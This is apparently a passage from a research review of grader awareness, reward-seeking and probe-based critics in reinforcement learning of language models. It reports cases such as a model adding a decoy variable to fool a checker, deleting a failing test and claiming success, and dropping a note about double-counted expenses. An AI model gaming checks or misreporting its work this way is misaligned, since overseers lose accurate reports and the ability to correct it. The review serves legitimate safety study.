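Awareness was low in transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of the model, so something about the training environments seems to trigger it. The researchers made training prompts look more like real use by adding more realistic user messages and parts of the software that surrounds a deployed model. The habits became less common and the reward fell, but awareness dropped only modestly. Other features of the training prompts must therefore also encourage the habits. This is easier to explain if at least some of the habits are learned responses to a familiar setting.

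Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behavior when it steered against grader awareness. It didn't test whether this awareness makes a model more inclined to exploit loopholes in general, but suggests steering toward grader awareness to find out.

### Steering toward automated grading

A small study of Qwen3.6-27B came fairly close to that experiment. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts that set the same task, except that one prompt in each pair stated that a script would check the answer and the other that a person would evaluate it. They took the average difference in activations between the two versions as a steering direction.

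Pushing the model toward the script made it choose more violent actions in text adventures, although it deceived and manipulated less in them. It also gave more answers that it knew to be false on a test of truthfulness, and cheated more on programming tasks where the solution was in the project's history. The model looked there in 15 of 100 attempts, compared with 6 when the researchers pushed it toward human evaluation.

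The steering direction mixes what the grader rewards with whether the grader is a human or a machine, and with whatever else the model associates with machines. In a follow-up analysis, its cosine similarity was 0.76 with a direction contrasting correctness with overall quality as the standard, and 0.66 with one contrasting machine with human evaluators. The similarity was still 0.54 with a direction that contrasted machines with people but involved no evaluation. The steering direction doesn't represent the existence of a grader, because both prompts in each pair mention one and the subtraction cancels it out. The follow-up analysis confirmed this, finding a similarity of 0.00 with a direction for merely mentioning grading.

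Some of the effects could come from a change in expected reward. On the truthfulness test, for example, the model sometimes reasoned that a common misconception was probably the official answer. But in one scenario the model could cause a man's death, and it is hard to see why a grading script would reward that. In the follow-up, the model made a lethal choice 54% of the time when steered weakly toward human evaluation and 88% of the time when steered equally weakly toward the script. Steering toward the two ends of a random direction gave 66% and 72%. The researchers suspect that the model has a different persona for automatically graded tasks. If they are right, steering can change much of the model's behavior through a concept related to grading without involving a predicted grade.

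### Evidence from other Claude models

In the earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described latent reasoning about grading as rare and presented two cases. In one, the user told the model not to use macros, but it used them anyway and put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. The verbalizer's output described this as a trick to mislead a checker.

In the other case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions of about 10% of the tokens mentioned a grader, and one was about being "penalized for deleting tests". The task prompt had mentioned the reward, so references to a grader aren't surprising. The reference to a penalty is closer to a score prediction, but the verbalizer's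 descriptions often include made-up details of this kind. The researchers didn't test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's behavior in either case.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an example that looks more like a prediction about a particular answer. While auditing expenses, the model noticed that adding two charges would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the verbalizer produced "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

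Such a signal would count as a forecast only if it were more common for mistakes that graders overlook than for mistakes they penalize. A handful of examples can't establish that, especially since the researchers mostly searched transcripts that other monitors had already flagged as concerning. Opus 5 can also evidently represent a grader when there isn't one. In an episode outside training, it had used a forbidden command to fetch a web page, and the researchers found a description of how a grader might see its actions.

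Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 measures grader awareness from what the model writes. Another Claude model read training episodes and marked those in which the model reasoned about a grader or reward that the prompt hadn't described. Among the longer agentic coding episodes, in which the model works through a task in many steps, a majority were already marked this way at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate then stayed fairly constant. In environments that train alignment, honesty and helpfulness, the rate was about 5% at the end.

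The steady rate covers written references to graders, while the increase in the Mythos 5 analysis mostly covers awareness that the model left unwritten, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The researchers also separated long episodes from short ones in the later analysis, because the rate depended heavily on length and the lengths changed during training. The Mythos 5 analysis describes no such separation. Taking a fixed 50 tokens from each episode would prevent longer episodes from scoring higher just because they contain more text, but they could still score higher if the model thinks about graders more during long tasks.

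Mythos 5.1 rarely cheated despite its frequent awareness of the grader. In a large family of agentic coding environments, it earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for the earlier Claude models that Anthropic tested.

### Teaching o3 opposite beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking, which means that a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run.

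In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4. Such tests are unreliable because a model may not believe what it reads in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented news articles, papers and textbooks that treated a false claim as fact.

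They trained two copies of each version. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. They then compared how often the two copies wrote comprehensions rather than loops:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed users' tastes over the grader's would have a negative gap. It matters that the grader's taste conflicts with someone else's, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume users shared it and write comprehensions to please them.

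The gap tended to grow from the earlier versions of o3 to the later ones, whether the opponent was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. When neither party was the grader, the gap stayed small and changed less. The same thing happened in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. What the model believed the grader rewarded had far more effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one.

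Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to exploit graders raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points. They trained other copies of that model to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. The method did less well on the coding evaluations, where the copy trained to please users showed little or no preference for users over the grader on three of the four.

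In these experiments, the model learns what the grader rewards from the documents. The grader gap measures whether the model uses that knowledge, not whether o3 had worked out what its real graders prefer. A model could also show a gap without predicting its score, by following the simple rule of doing whatever the grader rewards.

The result is still relevant to hidden critics, because an ordinary critic learns from rewards. In Beigi and colleagues' coding experiment, the model could learn that the grader had changed only from its rewards. The copies of o3, by contrast, changed their behavior after training on text about a grader, with no reward for either style. If they do estimate reward, the estimate must draw on general beliefs about graders and not only on a record of what earned reward before.

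The gap might also grow because, after more reinforcement learning, a model absorbs documents about graders more readily than documents about users or regulations. The small gaps between other parties rule out a general change in how the model treats authority, but not this explanation. Comparing how firmly each version held the new beliefs would help test it.

### Varied training and concepts from pretraining

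The mathematical framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If there are 100 environments, each with its own useful trick, training can reinforce each trick in only 1% of episodes, but it can reinforce working out what the grader rewards in all of them. With a single environment, the trick would get as much reinforcement as the general strategy.

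In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, a model that is less likely to reason about reward at the start needs more varied training for that reasoning to become dominant. The threshold for this is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The o3 results fit the general idea but don't test it, because they compare amounts of training rather than degrees of variety. Testing it would require training copies of one model on different numbers of environments with the same total computation.

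However, a model may already have the idea of a grader before reinforcement learning. Pretraining text contains many exams, marking schemes, unit tests and discussions of how developers train language models. A pretrained model could therefore already associate a self-contained programming task with someone checking the answer, and reinforcement learning would then strengthen that association wherever it helped earn reward. Text can teach a model about evaluators. The Nemotron model, for example, learned about a fictional evaluation company from documents.

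Mythos 5.1 already showed a high rate of written grader awareness at the start of reinforcement learning, which fits this explanation, although supervised fine-tuning could also have introduced the habit. Mythos 5's unwritten awareness and o3's grader gap both grew, which suggests that reinforcement learning then made the concept more active and increased its influence on behavior. To separate the two contributions, researchers could apply the sentence directions to a fixed set of transcripts at each stage of training, starting with the pretrained model.

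## Using a model's own activations as the critic during training

A signal in the activations counts as a critic only if training uses it to set the advantages. Choi and colleagues built this into their algorithm, POISE, which fits a small probe to the activations of the model it is training and uses the probe's predictions as the baseline. The grader still supplies the reward, unlike in the Countdown runs, where a probe's score was the reward.

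### What the probe reads and predicts

In each round, the model writes two answers to every question. From each answer, the probe gets three kinds of input:

- the average activation over the last few tokens of the question
- the average activation over the last few tokens of the reasoning
- the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, calculated separately for the whole output, the reasoning and the final answer

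Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

For Qwen3-4B, the activations come from layer 19 and each average covers ten tokens. An activation has 2,560 numbers, so the two averages and three entropies give the probe 5,123 inputs. The probe is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and POISE clips its predictions to the range 0 to 1.

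The target isn't the reward of the answer that the probe reads. It is the average reward of the other sampled answers to the same question:

target for answer i = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j

If the model writes eight answers and three of the seven others are right, the target for the remaining answer is 3/7, or about 0.43. POISE samples only two answers during training, so each answer's target is the other's reward, 0 or 1. A single reward is a very noisy measure of value, but the regression averages out much of the noise over thousands of examples.

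Choi and colleagues argue that this target makes the probe predict the question's value instead of checking the answer it reads, but a probe that only judged answers could also predict value quite well. Suppose half the questions have a value of 0.9 and half have a value of 0.1. If the answer the probe reads is right, the question is probably easy, and another answer to it has a 0.82 chance of being right, compared with 0.18 if the first answer is wrong. This is fine for a baseline, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the model forecasts its own success.

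### Why each answer takes its baseline from the other

A probe can predict different rewards for two correct answers to the same question. Suppose it predicts 0.8 from the activations of a confident answer and 0.4 from those of a hesitant one, and the grader gives both a reward of 1. If each answer used its own prediction as the baseline, the advantages would be +0.2 and +0.6, so training would reinforce the hesitant answer three times as strongly.

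In general, a baseline b(x, y) that depends on the answer y adds this term to the average update:

−E[ b(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

The term is zero if b is the same for every answer. If b varies with the answer, training pushes the model toward high R − b instead of high R. The model can then increase R − b by writing answers from which the probe predicts failure.

A probe that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones also shrinks the advantages used for training. If it predicts 0.9 for right answers and 0.1 for wrong ones, the advantages are only +0.1 and −0.1. If its predictions were perfect, the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

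POISE avoids this by swapping the predictions. The model samples the two answers independently, so a baseline read from one can't depend on what the other says. Suppose the first answer earns 1 and the second earns 0. The probe predicts 0.4 from the second answer's activations and 0.5 from the first's:

A₁ = 1 − 0.4 = +0.6

A₂ = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

RLOO with two answers would use the other answer's reward as the baseline, giving advantages of +1 and −1. If both answers were right, RLOO would give two zeros, while POISE would give +0.6 and +0.5 with the same predictions. POISE can therefore learn from pairs that give RLOO no training signal. It also computes the baselines before refitting the probe on the current batch, so that an answer's reward doesn't affect its own baseline through the probe's weights.

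The swap seems to matter a lot in practice. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on seven sets of competition problems. Average accuracy was 25.8% before training, 50.1% after POISE and 40.7% when each answer used its own activations for the baseline. However, the last run sampled one answer per question, so no other answer could supply the probe's target. The probe was presumably trained to predict the reward of the same answer its activations came from, which would cancel much of the advantage.

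### More questions or more answers per question

The other argument for POISE concerns how to spend a fixed number of samples. Suppose a batch of B samples contains m answers to each of B/m questions. Choi and colleagues show that the variance of the training update is

(1/B)·Σ_w + (m/B)·Σ_b

Here Σ_w measures how much the updates from different answers to one question vary, and Σ_b measures how much the average update varies from question to question. For a given baseline, neither depends on m, so the variance is lowest when every sample answers a different question. Sampling eight answers to one geometry problem improves the estimate of what helps with that problem but adds no information about the other problems in the training set.

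For example, if Σ_w = 3, Σ_b = 1 and B = 512, the variance is (3 + 8)/512, or 0.021, with eight answers per question and (3 + 2)/512, or 0.010, with two.

In GRPO, a larger group makes the average reward a better baseline, which lowers Σ_w, but it also leaves room for fewer questions, which raises the second term. A baseline predicted from activations doesn't need a large group. But the formula doesn't show that GRPO's groups are too large, because it holds the baseline's quality fixed.

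Choi and colleagues checked the formula on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, using fixed baselines and 64 samples per batch. At each of 20 training steps, the estimated variance was higher with 8 answers to each of 8 questions than with one answer to each of 64. The gap was larger when the questions came from several domains, where they are likely to vary more.

### The probe against a full-size critic

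To test the predictions on their own, Choi and colleagues also trained a separate critic for each of four models. Each critic started as a copy of the policy with an added output for value. It learned from the same 4,096 examples as the probe, and both then predicted the fraction of eight answers that would be right on new questions. These are averages over five datasets, two of mathematics and one each of code, tool use and instruction following:

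| Model | Critic's correlation | Probe's correlation | Critic's average error | Probe's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The probe had the higher correlation in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations and the lower error in 16. Its best result was on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, with a correlation of 0.870 and an error of 0.141. Some of that error is noise in the eight-answer averages. If the true value were 0.5, even a perfect prediction would differ from such an average by about 0.14.

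The comparison favors the probe because the critic used only the question, while the probe also used a complete answer. In a similar test on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, a probe that used only activations from the question had a correlation of about 0.57, below the critic's 0.68. The probe's advantage therefore seems to come more from having the answer than from any special access to the model's forecast. A fairer comparison would be with the kind of critic that *Le Critique* (2026) describes, which can use the other sampled answers and their rewards.

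The critics may also have been undertrained. On code, the critic for Qwen3-4B had a correlation of 0.06, which suggests that it hardly learned the task. A few thousand examples are plenty for a linear regression but not many for a network with billions of weights.

### Training in six domains

Choi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO, a version of OLMo from just before its developers' own reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The 92,000 training questions covered mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what programs do) and reasoning about tables. One of the comparison methods was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. These are the average scores on 17 benchmarks:

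| Method | Answers per question | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO with a full-size critic | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

The comparison between POISE and RLOO is the most controlled, because the two methods differ only in the baseline. POISE scored 1.7 points higher than RLOO on Qwen3-4B and 1.6 points higher on OLMo-3-7B. RLOO also did about as well as DAPO despite its much cruder baseline. This is consistent with the variance result, although DAPO differs from RLOO in other ways.

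POISE's lead over PPO is less convincing. On Qwen3-4B, it comes entirely from the two logic benchmarks, where POISE averaged 22.3 and PPO 13.5. On the other 15, PPO was ahead by about 0.2 points on average. On OLMo-3-7B, the two science benchmarks account for the whole lead. The safer conclusion is that the probe did about as well as a full-size critic. That is still impressive for a linear regression, since the critic roughly doubles the resources needed for training.

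A different training procedure might also have produced a better critic. *S3AC* (2026) pretrains the critic before policy training starts, then gives it a learning rate five times the policy's and two passes over each batch. Choi and colleagues start their PPO critic from the policy's weights and don't describe pretraining it.

When the training questions were all mathematics, POISE mainly saved time. In an earlier version of the work, Choi and colleagues reported that on Qwen3-4B, POISE reached 50.0% after 36 hours of training and DAPO reached 50.8% after 49 hours.

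### Value within an answer

POISE gives every token in an answer the same advantage, as GRPO does. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, use activations to estimate value at many points within an answer. Their method, Hista, trains no probe. It takes the last-layer activations from a group of answers to the same question and looks for the k points whose activations are most similar to those at the current point. The value estimate is a weighted average of the rewards that followed:

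V(s) = Σ ω_i·r_i / Σ ω_i, where ω_i = 1/distance(s, s_i)

Chen and colleagues compared these estimates with the success rates of 20 continuations sampled from each point. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Hista's average error on general mathematics was 0.145, compared with 0.208 for the group average and 0.187 for a PPO critic already trained on the same data. Hista was also more accurate than both on science, general questions and code. Adding Hista to DAPO raised the average benchmark score of most models by about 0.5 to 2 points.

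As described, it compares each point with every other point for the same question, which seems to include later points in the same answer. If so, the answer's own reward leaks into its baseline, which POISE's swap is designed to prevent.

Chen and colleagues also found that the PPO critic's estimates stayed close to the group's average reward. The critic had mostly learned how hard each question was, which may help explain why POISE could match PPO with one value per answer.

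Other methods train small critics on activations the model has already computed. *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a small network to predict the final reward from the model's initial reasoning state. The critic in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reuses activations without sending gradients back into them, so training the critic can't change them.

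### Where the prediction comes from

POISE shows that a linear readout of signals inside the model, including hidden activations and entropy, can predict expected reward well enough to guide training. On mathematics with Qwen3-4B, entropy alone gave a correlation of about 0.78 with measured success, compared with 0.82 for the reasoning activations alone and 0.83 for all the signals together. The choice of layer made little difference. The full probe still reached 0.81 with activations from layer 1, where the model has done very little processing, presumably because it also had the entropies.

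The training results follow the same order. In the mathematics runs, POISE reached 46.3% with entropy alone, 48.7% with reasoning activations alone and 50.1% with all inputs. Much of the useful information is therefore the model's uncertainty while writing, which can already be seen in its output probabilities.

The run closest to the idea of a hidden forecast used only the question's activations and one answer per question. Accuracy reached 47.5%, so a prediction available before the first word of the answer can serve as a baseline. A run that subtracted the same constant from every reward would help show how much the prediction contributed.

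A separate model can predict a policy's reward without using the policy's activations. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a BERT model alongside the policy to predict the policy's success from the question's text, and uses the predictions to skip questions that are probably too easy or too hard.

POISE's reward prediction meets the criterion of being used in learning because its developers wrote code that subtracts the prediction from the reward. The experiments give no evidence that the language model itself combines the regression's 5,123 inputs into a value estimate.

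*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) argues that critic-free training already involves something like value. Gradients sent back through the attention layers carry information about how changing an earlier activation would affect later tokens and so the reward. This might explain why methods like GRPO work as well as they do. But the signal resembles the slope of the value function more than its level, and it arises only in the backward pass, after the grader has scored the answer, so the model can't use it as a forecast while writing.

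### What refitting implies

POISE refits its probe at every step, using the new answers and a store of recent ones. On Qwen3-4B, the average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 in the first 100 steps, yet the probe's accuracy on validation questions stayed steady throughout training. Choi and colleagues don't report a run with a frozen probe, so it isn't clear how much refitting was needed.

There are two main reasons a frozen probe might fail, and they have different implications for hidden critics.

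A model's success rates change during training. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of estimating how hard each question is for a model during GRPO, including past results, similarity to other questions and the model's entropy. The errors began to grow after about 40 steps. All of them exceeded 0.25, while two independent sets of samples from the same model differed by only about 0.17. If a frozen probe reads the model's estimate of its own chances, its predictions should rise as the model improves. They should stay the same, and so become too low, if it reads general difficulty.

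The model can also start to represent the same information differently. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed set of features through training. The overlap between the features active in the trained model and those active in the original fell from 1.0 to 0.716, and the features changed most in the layers near the output. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that the performance of probes on small language models fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the activations still contained the information. A linear map from the new activations to the old ones, fitted without labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases.

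A model may have a stable value estimate even if the regression needs refitting, because the estimate could have moved within the activations, with later layers adjusting to its new position. But refitting throughout training can also hide the absence of such an estimate, because the regression learns the new success rates from fresh rewards whether or not the model tracks them.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by freezing a probe before training and correcting only for the change in representation, using a map from the new activations to the old ones. They would fit the map on unrelated text, because a map fitted on the test questions might reproduce the old predictions. They would then test the probe on questions the model failed before training but could solve afterward. Higher predictions on those questions would suggest that the activations track the model's own chance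 of success, whereas unchanged predictions would suggest that earlier updates came from refitting the probe.

### Training pressure on the probe

When a probe's score is the reward, a model can learn to raise the score without getting better at the task, as happened on Countdown. POISE largely removes this incentive, because an answer's activations affect only the other answer's baseline. If the probe is wrong, the updates become noisier but still optimize the grader's reward.

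*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training models to move their activations to the harmless or honest side of a probe's boundary. When the probe was frozen, the activations crossed the boundary but the models' behavior stayed the same. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, the models became less harmful and more honest. New probes fitted afterward detected the unwanted property about as well as before, so the training had not hidden it from linear probes.

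Even a frozen probe can work if the model being trained can't alter the activations the probe reads. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward Gemma-3-12B-IT for correcting or retracting its own false claims. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could change its reward only by changing what it wrote. The reward also depended on whether the text was clear and on topic.

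After 360 steps, the trained model made about 10% fewer false claims on its own. The reduction was 58% when the probes also flagged doubtful claims for the model to fix and chose the best of 32 attempts. Prasad and colleagues then ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations and found that they selected good corrections about as often as before. In this case, learning the intended behavior was apparently easier for the model than fooling the probes, though the researchers caution that this could change with more training.
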